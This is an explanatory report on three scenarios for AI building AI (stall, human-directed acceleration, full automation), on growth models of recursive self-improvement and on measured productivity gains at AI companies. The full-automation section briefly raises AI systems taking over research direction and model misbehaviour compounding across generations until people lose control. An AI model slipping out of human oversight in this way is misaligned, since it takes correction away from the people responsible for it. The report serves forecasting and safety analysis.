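# Three scenarios for AI-driven AI research: stalled progress, human-directed acceleration and full automation

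## The three scenarios and the terms needed to compare them

AI-driven AI research is the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. "AI research" here means all the scientific and engineering work that makes these systems more capable, from writing code to choosing experiments. Frontier companies, meaning those with the most capable current models, already use their own models to write most of the code and run many of the experiments. People still decide what to work on and whether to believe the results.

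Nobody knows how long that division of labour will last, or how much faster it will make AI improve. In June 2026 Marina Favaro and Jack Clark described three possible futures in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from a unit of the company that makes the Claude models. In the stall scenario, models stop getting much more capable while the existing ones spread through the economy. In the human-directed scenario, AI does most of the research and companies keep growing more efficient, but people choose the direction. In the full-automation scenario, AI systems design and build their own successors, and that includes choosing what to research. The process at work there is recursive self-improvement: each system builds a better one, which builds a better one again. (The short names for the scenarios are not the authors' own.)

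### How a company builds a frontier model

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. A company first sets these numbers through pretraining, in which its computers go through an enormous amount of text and adjust the numbers slightly whenever the model predicts the next piece of text badly. In further training, the model attempts tasks such as fixing a bug, and the computers adjust the numbers to make successful attempts more likely. A large training run can occupy thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, so companies are reluctant to use one to test a new idea. Researchers first try the idea on small models, measure whether it helps, and use the few ideas that succeed in the large run.

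*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, divides AI research by the two main jobs at AI companies. Research engineers write the code for experiments, keep it from crashing, fix bugs, look for efficiencies and assemble datasets. Research scientists propose hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve computing power. The jobs overlap a good deal. The policy writer Dean Ball notes in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* that OpenAI gives people in both roles the title "Member of the Technical Staff". He describes most of their work as a grind for small gains, with only occasional attempts at something new.

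Those gains are improvements in algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a developer gets from a fixed amount of compute. Compute is the computing power a company uses to train models, run them and test research ideas. Efficiency rises when a developer changes a model's design so it learns more from the same text, cleans up the training data, or speeds up the software that runs the chips. Ball cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that human-driven research improves efficiency roughly fourfold a year within a single company. This gain multiplies with any growth in the company's compute. A developer that doubles its training compute in a year and also becomes four times as efficient can train a model that would have needed eight times its original compute a year earlier.

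Direction-setting means deciding which problems to work on, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. It requires research judgment, which people in the field often call research taste. Favaro and Clark illustrate it with the way employees gain responsibility. A newcomer might have to fix a broken export button. A more experienced employee has to find out why the network slows down under heavy load, and must also work out how to investigate it. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. Favaro and Clark report that Claude can now handle the first two kinds of assignment but that large gaps remain in the third.

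Setting research direction is also partly political. A researcher with a new idea may spend months refining it, winning over colleagues and persuading managers to allocate scarce compute to it. Ball thinks this negotiation will be much harder to automate than coding.

### Uplift and acceleration

People often confuse two quantities when making claims about AI speeding up AI research. Uplift is how many times more a person produces with AI than without it. Acceleration is how many times faster models improve now than they did in some earlier period. A company can have high uplift but little acceleration.

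Suppose a research project takes ten days. People spend four of them writing code and thinking, and the other six waiting for an experiment to run on the chips. If the staff get a threefold uplift, their four days shrink to one and a third, but the six days of waiting don't change, so the project takes about seven and a third days. The company finishes projects 1.36 times as fast. Even infinitely fast staff would raise that only to 1.67 times. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The part of a process that has not sped up, called the bottleneck, limits the speed of the whole.

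Real companies are more flexible than this. Idle staff can start a second project while the first one runs, or design experiments that need fewer chips. But extra labour can only partly replace compute. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company needs compute to find out which of its researchers' ideas work, and researchers to come up with experiments worth running.

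Ryan Greenblatt offers a rough formula for the trade-off in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

research progress = L^0.55 × C^0.45

Here L is the factor by which staff work faster and C is the factor by which compute for experiments has grown. If L is 3 and C stays at 1, research goes 1.83 times as fast. The models' rate of improvement rises by less, because part of their improvement comes from larger training runs rather than better algorithms. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of progress to algorithms and one third to scale. Only the algorithmic share speeds up, so the acceleration is 2/3 × 1.83 + 1/3, or about 1.55. On these numbers, doubling the pace of model improvement would take an uplift (L) of about 5.3.

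Greenblatt says the exponents are his guesses. He also finds 0.3 or 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible, and with those values the same threefold uplift gives a result from about 1.3 to 1.8. The formula is useful mainly because it shows that the result depends on how much of the work is labour, how much is compute, and how much of progress comes from research.

Uplift can overstate the gain in value. An employee who would need four times as long to redo last week's tasks without AI has not necessarily produced four times as much value, since some of those tasks were worth doing only because AI made them quick. Uplift also has a different baseline from acceleration. It compares a person using AI with the same person using none, while acceleration compares this year with an earlier one, when people may already have been using AI.

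The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports both numbers for one company, Anthropic, from an assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In October 2026 Anthropic employees who used its strongest internal model put their productivity at around 12 times what it would be without AI. The company's models were improving at an estimated 1.9 times their earlier rate. METR regarded the employees' answers as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Greenblatt's formula gives some reason to agree, because an uplift of 12 should produce an acceleration of nearly three, well above 1.9, even with no extra compute for experiments.

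### The scenarios as Favaro and Clark describe them

The essay comes from an interested party, since Anthropic sells the models whose research abilities it describes. Anthropic set up the Anthropic Institute in March 2026 as a business unit under Clark, one of the company's co-founders, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026). By November the company was preparing what could be the largest initial stock offering ever, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A forecast of rapid progress is good for a company in that position, and much of the evidence for this one is internal data that outsiders cannot check. However, Favaro and Clark warn that some of their own productivity figures are too high, and they write that Anthropic would expect to slow down or pause if its rivals verifiably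 did the same. None of this settles whether the forecast is right, but it is a reason to look for evidence from elsewhere.

**The stall scenario** could come about in several ways. Curves that look exponential may turn out to be S-curves, which rise steeply and then flatten. More compute and data may not be able to give AI systems the judgment that separates a great researcher from a competent one. Progress would then have to wait for a new idea, such as a replacement for the Transformer, the design underlying all current frontier models. A shortage of chips, electricity or grid connections could also stall progress, as might a sudden shock to the supply of any of these.

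Favaro and Clark expect large changes even if AI capabilities stop improving, because the economy has barely absorbed existing models. They picture a 100-person company doing the work of 1,000 people, with each employee at the top of a pyramid of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own). They do not describe what researchers at an AI company would do then, but if judgment is what AI lacks, people would presumably continue to supply it.

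They include the stall "for completeness" but do not believe it is likely, because every capability they can measure has followed the same rising curve, which has not flattened. This is real evidence, but it is weaker than it sounds because the easiest abilities to measure are those with clear instructions and checkable answers. Toner and colleagues point out that "messy" tasks, with vague goals and a lot of context, hardly figure in current evaluations. They also note that when no bottleneck has appeared, an observer cannot easily tell whether none exists or whether progress has yet to reach one.

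Favaro and Clark think the evidence points to **the human-directed scenario**. AI development becomes substantially automated, and each gain in efficiency helps to produce the next. A company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Its staff would set research directions, judge the results and build tools to check the AI systems' output. Favaro and Clark also expect people to use this productivity for harm, such as surveillance of whole populations or manipulation tailored to each individual.

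Amdahl's law also applies here. Anthropic has already found that its engineers cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it, and that its employees now generate far more ideas than the company can pursue. So a company that does the work of one a thousand times its size does not improve its models a thousand times as fast, for the same reason that the threefold uplift above did not triple the pace.

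**The full-automation scenario** requires the technical trends to continue and AI systems to acquire the ingenuity needed for transformative ideas. AI systems then run what Favaro and Clark call a "virtual lab" inside the company, and its pace depends on the supply of compute and how quickly the systems find new efficiencies. People shift most of their effort to oversight and verification. Favaro and Clark are least sure what happens to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. The systems might solve it, or might be wise enough to halt development if they could not. Alternatively, the occasional misbehaviour of present models might compound from one generation to the next until people lose control. Life outside the laboratory could still change slowly, because some knowledge, such as a drug's effects over decades, takes time to gather however intelligent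 the systems are.

Favaro and Clark call this future plausible and "not inevitable", and they say it could arrive sooner than most institutions are prepared for. They don't give a probability for it.

Research judgment divides the second scenario from the third, and the essay makes two arguments about it, one more cautious than the other. The cautious argument grants that models may never acquire it. Breakthroughs such as the Transformer come years apart, and progress between them consists mostly of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Models are good at that, so people who do little besides choosing directions can steer far more work than before. The bolder argument is that judgment may be one more ability that models lack for a while and then pick up, as happened with explaining why a joke is funny. Anthropic's early tests of models choosing the next step in a research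 session give this some support, though on a narrow measure. Toner and colleagues report the natural objection that the tasks AI has taken over so far may differ systematically from the rest because they are unusually easy to specify and grade. If so, fast progress on them only means reaching sooner the point where progress stalls.

The idea behind full automation is much older than language models. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last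 invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, a forecast that Vernor Vinge later quoted in *Technological Singularity*. "Unquestionably" is too strong, because a machine that can design a better one might make only a small improvement, or take a long time to make the next. If each improvement is smaller and harder to find than the last, there need be no explosion. Good also assumes a more capable machine than Favaro and Clark do, since his beats people at every intellectual activity and full automation needs only one that can do AI research.

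### Two questions, and a fourth possibility

The three scenarios differ in whether AI progress at least keeps its present pace and in who sets its direction. In the stalled scenario, progress slows. In the other two, it continues at the present pace or faster, with humans setting the direction under human-directed acceleration and AI systems setting it under full automation.

The questions are more independent than the essay's list suggests, because automating the work does not determine the pace of progress. Hyperdimensional considers how large numbers of automated researchers might change the fourfold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, which Ball writes as 400 percent. If much remains to be found, ten times as many researchers might raise it to 4,000 percent. If human researchers have already been finding most of what is practical, the figure might be 800 percent, or only 480.

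A slow pace also does not guarantee that people are in charge. Toner and colleagues describe a possibility they call "fizzle", in which AI systems take over more and more of the research, but each round yields too little to drive the next, and capabilities level off early. If that automation went far enough, AI systems would choose the direction of research even though progress had stalled. Favaro and Clark's three scenarios do not include this case.

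Companies need not go through all three scenarios, or go through them in a fixed order. A stall could come before or after full automation, and a new architecture could end a stall that had lasted for years. The human-directed scenario could also be permanent. Toner and colleagues describe an "expanding pie", in which each round of automation uncovers a new kind of contribution that only people can make. Progress might then be very fast, with people still central to it.

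## Models of AI improving AI: when progress slows, holds steady or speeds up

I. J. Good expected an intelligence explosion as soon as machines could design better machines. Whether one follows depends on two opposing effects. Better AI supplies more research effort, which brings the next improvement sooner. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work. Most attempts to weigh these effects use a version of an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to explain economic growth.

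### The growth equation and r

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, illustrates the problem with a toy example. A company has enough chips to run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. But if each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the second takes a month and a half, and progress speeds up. Progress holds steady if each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the one before.

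The equation puts this in general form:

dA/dt = c × E^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of the software, meaning how much useful work a company gets from a fixed amount of compute. The left-hand side is the speed at which A rises. E is research effort, and c is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for how researchers get in each other's way. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.5 times as fast, because some duplicate work or wait for each other's results. The exponent β (beta) reflects how much harder improvements become to find. If β is zero, a team of constant size improves the software by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.5, the team's yearly percentage gain falls by about 30% each time the software doubles.

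Progress can still hold steady if research effort keeps growing. When effort doubles every year, software settles into doubling λ/β times a year. This ratio, called r, is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research effort. Economists can estimate it from the past, when people did nearly all the research.

Now suppose AI does all the research and the company's compute stays fixed. Software that is twice as good lets the same chips do twice as much research, so effort grows in step with A. Putting A in place of E gives:

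dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β)

The percentage growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Growth speeds up as the software improves if λ is larger than β, which means r is above 1. It holds steady if r is exactly 1 and slows if r is below 1.

The table shows two cases, both with λ at 0.6 and a first doubling that takes 30 days. Forethought guesses that a doubling would take a month or two just after full automation, compared with about six months when it wrote in 2025.

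| | r = 1.2 (β = 0.5) | r ≈ 0.7 (β = 0.86) |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling compared with the last | 7% shorter | 20% longer |
| Second doubling | 28 days | 36 days |
| Fifth doubling | 23 days | 62 days |
| Tenth doubling | 16 days | 152 days |
| All ten together | about 7 months | about 25 months |

With r at 1.2, each doubling is shorter than the last by the same proportion, so infinitely many fit into about 15 months. Real software cannot improve without limit on fixed chips. As it approached the limit, β would rise, r would fall below 1 and growth would level off. Forethought sees no reason for this limit to lie just above human ability, since humans are presumably only the first species clever enough to do science.

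Progress can still be fast at first when r is below 1. In the right-hand column, the software improves about a thousandfold in a little over two years before a doubling again takes six months. How abruptly the pace changes also depends on λ, which reflects the penalty for parallel work. Forethought's own example with r at 0.7 leaves out this penalty, in effect setting λ to 1, so each doubling takes 35% longer than the last instead of 20%.

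The equation also treats improvement as continuous, but companies work in rounds, and a round may include a training run that lasts months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that growth cannot approach infinity in a finite time unless the length of each round rapidly approaches zero, which makes the most explosive outcomes harder to reach than the economists' models suggest. Short of that, growth could still be faster than exponential. Forethought suggests that companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. A 30-fold gain could cut a run to a third of its length and still leave a tenfold gain for a larger model.

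### What a fixed human share does to the speed-up

Effort grows in step with A only if AI does all the research. In the human-directed scenario people keep part of it, and Amdahl's law applies. If people keep a share h of the work, measured by the time it took before automation, and AI does the rest s times faster, then:

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1−h)/s)

If automation makes 90% of the work 100 times faster, that part takes 0.9% of the original total time. The other 10% takes as long as before, so the whole job takes 10.9% of the original time, a speed-up of about 9. Even if the automated part were a million times faster, the overall speed-up would stay just below 10.

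Favaro and Clark's cautious argument in the Anthropic essay was that progress would keep compounding while people concentrated on setting direction, a single-digit percentage of the work. If that share is 5% and people do it no faster than before, the work as a whole can't become more than 20 times as fast. Speeding up the other 95% tenfold makes the whole about 7 times as fast, and speeding it up a hundredfold makes the whole about 17 times as fast. Going from a hundredfold to a thousandfold would be a huge technical achievement, but the whole would still be less than 20 times as fast.

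So a fixed human share allows a large one-off gain, but the gain doesn't compound. If staff and compute also stay constant, research effort stops growing once it reaches the ceiling. Under the growth equation, progress then slows again from its new, higher pace because improvements keep getting harder to find.

For the acceleration to continue, the human share has to keep shrinking. Halving it from 5% to 2.5% raises the ceiling from 20 to 40. AI could help by sorting through ideas and preparing the evidence so that people decide faster. People could also stop making some decisions, which would move the company towards full automation. If the human role stays fixed, acceleration in the human-directed scenario will eventually level off unless something else, such as hiring or new compute, keeps adding to research effort.

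In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University (not the Jones who devised the growth equation), develops a more general version that applies to any field of research. His result depends on the share of tasks AI can do, how well it does them, and how much the slowest tasks hold back the rest. At his middle setting for this last factor, tasks combine as they do in Amdahl's law, but the research group can also move its budget around.

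Suppose machines account for a third of a group's spending and become infinitely productive at the tasks they already do. Amdahl's law alone would give a speed-up of 1.5. Jones gets 2.25, because the machine tasks now cost nothing and the group can spend the savings on the human tasks, making them 1.5 times as fast. This assumes that the group can hire more people of the same quality at the same wage, which is doubtful for the few people whose judgment a frontier company trusts with its largest training runs.

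How much AI speeds up progress depends far more on how many tasks it can do than on how well it does them. If infinitely productive AI takes over a quarter of the tasks people now do, progress speeds up at most fourfold. If it takes over 90%, the limit is 225-fold. A tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over roughly half of the human tasks, however good it is at them.

It is hard to measure how strongly slow tasks hold back research. Jones relies partly on a study he co-wrote, which estimated how a team's output depends on its individual members across hundreds of scientific and technical fields. But weak colleagues may not hold back a team in the same way that scarce chips hold back AI agents. His simpler argument is that a computer takes a minute to do a matrix calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up by anything like that factor.

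Jones expects superintelligent AI to speed up progress enormously in fields that are nearly all thinking, such as pure mathematics and software design, and modestly in fields where experiments are a large share of the work, such as drug development. AI research falls somewhere in between, because its experiments need expensive chips but no patients or particle accelerators.

### What past data suggest about r

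Forethought's estimates of r start from work by Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI. Epoch compared how quickly image-recognition software became more efficient with how quickly the number of researchers in the field grew. Its central estimate for r was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. For other kinds of software, the central estimates ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

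Forethought then adjusts these figures by judgment. Techniques applied after a model's main training multiply the gains from better training, which might raise r by up to a factor of two. Software progress also gives models new abilities, as well as reducing the compute needed for old ones, which might double r again. These adjustments bring the estimate to between 1 and 4. Forethought then lowers it to a final range of 0.5 to 2, because the past gains happened while compute was growing quickly.

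A second report, Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), cites a central value of 1.2 for r, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. It gives software alone about a 50% chance of producing accelerating progress. Adding AI that designs better chips raises this to about 75%, and adding robots that build them raises it to about 90%, leaving aside any human decision to slow down. An estimate near 50% is appropriate for software alone because the measured values of r come mostly from older and narrower kinds of software, and each of the adjustments is big enough to move r across the threshold for acceleration.

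In Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden give about a 60% chance that software improvements would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten years into that time. In a longer account of the paper, they describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its specific numbers.

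### Whether more thinking can replace experiments

The reduction for fixed compute is the most disputed step. Even with millions of tireless researchers, an AI company would have to test their ideas, which usually means training a model.

In March 2024, interviewers for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine a company where every employee has 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. This would give the company 900 times as much cognitive labour, while compute for experiments would keep growing at its usual rate. Most of the researchers said the main constraint would be the time experiments take to run. They guessed that overall progress might be 2 to 20 times faster.

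The most cautious expected three years of normal progress to take two years, and the most optimistic expected 60 years of progress to take three. They also disagreed about whether the speedup would grow or shrink over time. One expected progress to be ten times faster than normal at first but only about three times faster over a longer period, as would happen if r were below 1. Another expected it to start at three times the normal pace and rise to between five and ten times.

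Much of their disagreement was about small experiments. The interviewers asked how much faster the experimental part of a project would go if AI researchers ran every test at the smallest useful scale. One person said 5% faster, and another said ten times faster. Small tests use little compute, but their results can fail to carry over to larger models. One researcher pointed out that training on human feedback may not improve GPT-2, an early, tiny language model, even though it works well on GPT-3 and GPT-4.

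The interviews can't settle this question, because they covered only five people from the interviewers' own professional network and took place before companies had today's coding agents. But even the most optimistic of them expected only a twentyfold speed-up from 900 times the labour.

Economists describe this kind of disagreement with the **elasticity of substitution**, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. If salaries rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, σ is the percentage by which a company will raise its compute per employee to do the same research as cheaply as possible. When σ is above 1, compute and employees are good substitutes. When it is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either holds back research. At zero, research needs them in fixed proportions, so more of one is useless without more of the other.

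Small differences in σ have a large effect when one input grows 900-fold and the other stays constant. The next table assumes that thinking and compute start out equally important and uses λ = 0.6 to convert effort into pace.

| σ | Research effort rises by a factor of | Software progress speeds up by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 240 | 27 |
| 1 | 30 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |

In the bottom row, even infinite thinking would at most double effort. Greenblatt's formula, in which labour and compute have fixed exponents, is the case where σ equals 1.

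In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out what each case means for a feedback loop on fixed compute. If σ is above 1, the condition for runaway growth is still r above 1. If σ equals 1, only the part of research that depends on labour feeds the loop, so r must be multiplied by labour's exponent. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, an r of 1.2 falls to 0.66 and the loop dies out. Forethought's central estimate of 1.2 already includes a reduction for fixed compute, however, so multiplying it by labour's exponent would correct for compute twice. If σ is below 1, runaway growth requires improvements to become easier to find as software gets better. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because a constant team of humans could then have set off an explosion by themselves.

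One estimate of σ uses data from four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to staff over that period, and the companies responded by using much more compute per employee. On this reading of the data, σ is 2.58, which means that cognitive work can easily replace compute.

Whitfill and Wu then measured compute instead as the number of experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. If staff were a good substitute for experiments, the companies would have shifted spending towards staff, but they did not. With this measure, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that research needs compute and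 staff in fixed proportions.

Neither number deserves much confidence. Both rest on 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and on wage data that Whitfill and Wu pieced together partly from job postings. With no direct figures for research compute, Whitfill and Wu set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of frontier-scale experiments never changed, which is a serious weakness in an estimate of how companies respond to the price of experiments.

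*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later Epoch estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. A wrong but constant ratio would not affect σ, but if the ratio changed over the decade, both estimates could be off. The higher estimate also drops to 0.89, just below 1, when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices another way.

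The two estimates differ on how close to the frontier experiments must be. Forethought argues that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so researchers can run more experiments with the same hardware. If researchers could train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, everyone with a laptop could run experiments of that size. This helps if such experiments remain informative. But if researchers need results from close to the frontier, the advantage disappears, because better algorithms raise the frontier by as much as they reduce the compute needed to reach the old one. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute, which Forethought takes as a sign that researchers can learn a lot from small experiments. However, it is easier to predict how a known method will scale than to find out whether a new one will work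 at all.

Past improvements seem to have favoured large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that better pretraining algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 2.5 a year at frontier scale, but only 1.5 at small scale. If good algorithms help only as training runs grow, AI researchers with fixed compute would soon find few further improvements. But companies that planned ever larger runs had good reason to look for algorithms that suited those runs. Researchers with fixed compute might look for a different kind, and no frontier company has tried working under that limit.

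### A calibration from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues have made the most complete attempt so far to put current numbers into a model of this kind. The nine economists, two of them at METR, ask what it would take for progress to accelerate without any growth in human staff, compute or other outside inputs. They avoid using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term. Some people apply it to any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only to fully autonomous growth, as Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) explain in a METR note with the same title as the paper, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

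The paper measures capability with Epoch's capabilities index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. In the feedback loop, more research effort makes software more efficient, more efficient software produces a more capable model, and a more capable model adds research effort.

For the first link, Cunningham and colleagues use estimates that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, which puts r at 1. For the second, past models suggest that tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 7 points must roughly triple research effort, which works out to an increase of about 15% per point. One point is the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and its successor, Opus 4.8.

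The third link is the hard one. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Estimates of uplift on engineering tasks at that time varied and did not clearly show a gain. In spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated their own uplift at fourfold. If uplift rose evenly from none to fourfold over the 16 points, each point added about 9%. Seven points would then multiply effort by 1.9, well short of the three needed, so on these numbers the loop was not strong enough to sustain an acceleration.

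The fourfold uplift is probably too high, and it refers to people's tasks, whereas research effort also includes compute. Both make the true figure lower than 9%. But an average over 16 points doesn't show any rise along the way, and Cunningham and colleagues think the later points were worth more than the earlier ones. Anthropic's staff had raised their estimate to about 12 by October, but that was with a stronger model, so the value of each point may have risen by less than this suggests.

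The threshold is just as uncertain. The paper lists one estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year when all software improvements are counted. Replacing the threefold figure with this one, and keeping everything else the same, lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, and the loop is then already strong enough for progress to accelerate. The small-scale figure of 1.5 raises the threshold to about 42%, and the loop is then far too weak for progress to accelerate. Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They are least certain about how much better models affect the rate of algorithmic progress, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

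Cunningham and colleagues also describe how an acceleration could be real but temporary, which they call a "growth spurt". Suppose training a model involves two processes and AI can improve only one of them. As the cost of that process approaches zero, the other accounts for nearly all of the remaining cost, and further improvements to the first achieve almost nothing. Some software also has little room to improve. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

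They cite some evidence of this from a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. AI agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their returns diminished much faster than those from human labour, and progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. This evidence covers only one task and, for the agents, one run. If the pattern holds more widely, AI could be excellent at optimisation with checkable results, while people would still have to supply new architectures and other ideas that are expensive to test. Algorithmic efficiency could then improve faster for a time without a matching gain in general ability.

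### What each scenario requires

These models describe the pace of AI progress. They represent human control over its direction only through the share of the work that people keep, which is a rough measure because a small share might include all the important decisions or none of them.

| Quantity | Stall | Human-directed scenario | Full automation with accelerating progress | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
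| Share of research that people keep | Can be large or small | Above zero, and shrinking if the speed-up is to continue | Zero | No direct measure in these papers |
| r, the return to research | Below 1 once outside inputs stop growing | Can be below 1 if staff and compute keep growing | Above 1 on fixed compute | Forethought's range is 0.4 to 3.6 |
| σ, between thinking and compute | Below 1, with compute flat | Can be below 1 if compute keeps growing | Above 1, or close to it with a high r | 2.58 or −0.10 |
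| Research effort gained per index point | Stays below the threshold | Can stay below it | About 15% or more on the main calibration | About 9%, from self-reported uplift |

The human-directed scenario requires the least of the three, because software can improve at a steady rate even with r at 0.7, as long as companies keep adding staff and compute. A stall becomes likely if those inputs stop growing while r is below 1, for instance because chips or power run short. Progress could also stall under full automation. If AI did all the research on fixed compute with r at 0.7, the result would be the "fizzle" that Toner and colleagues describe.

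The link between compute and capability is the best measured, since researchers can compare many models of different sizes. Even there, treating better algorithms as equivalent to more compute requires a further assumption. The quantities that distinguish the scenarios are the least well measured. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for the share of research budgets that AI companies spend on running AI researchers, and almost no usable evidence on how much research effort a more capable model adds.

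Companies could measure σ much more directly than outsiders can. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute, then comparing how much progress they make. They admit this would be expensive. Using AI agents for the extra labour would cost less, and it would be cheaper still to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

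## Code output and staff productivity at AI companies

Cunningham and colleagues based part of their calibration on Anthropic engineers' own estimate that AI had made them four times as productive. Favaro and Clark published a similar estimate in their June 2026 essay, along with two figures based on counts of code. All three figures reflect a large change in how Anthropic's staff work, but inferring a rate of research progress from any of them takes several doubtful steps.

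### Anthropic's figures

Programmers at a software company work on a shared body of code. To change it, a programmer submits a proposal, called a pull request, and a colleague reviews it. If the colleague approves, the programmer merges the change into the shared code.

As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the lines of code that Anthropic merged. Before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude's share was in the low single digits. Anthropic's leaders have also cited a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure is more cautious because Anthropic's attribution system misses some of Claude's work, and the lines not credited to Claude include files that other software generated automatically.

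This share does not measure how much more the company produces. If engineers wrote as much as before and Claude added four lines for each of theirs, total output would be five times as high. If Claude only typed what engineers would otherwise have typed, its share could be the same with no growth in output.

Favaro and Clark report that the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The essay's opening instead gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025, which would imply slightly more growth, since output had already begun to rise in 2025. They say the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

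The productivity estimate comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, a model then in internal use, as they would have without any AI. The question was about the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, presumably to exclude work that only AI made worth doing. Favaro and Clark expect the true gain was somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. The twelvefold estimates from October came from informal polls on Slack, according to Infobae.

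Taken literally, fourfold productivity is a very strong claim. In his article for Redwood Research, Greenblatt suggests it could mean that Anthropic would do just as well without AI if all its technical staff could do four hours of work in every hour. Someone who finishes many tasks four times as fast might not come close to that gain overall.

### Self-reports compared with measured times

The best-known test of such estimates is a randomised trial by METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers to work on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each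 task, whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took the developers 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted a reduction of nearly 40%.

The slowdown result is now dated. The models were much weaker than those of 2026, the projects had unusually high standards, and fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues warned at the time that AI might still be useful in other settings, and that later models might help in this one. The lasting finding is that people who had just done the work misjudged AI's effect on their own time by about 40 percentage points.

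METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten developers who returned from the first trial (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for 47 new recruits (from 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because the trial tended to miss the people and tasks that AI helped most. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants withheld some tasks for the same reason, and one completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

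METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and participants who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure the size of the speedup.

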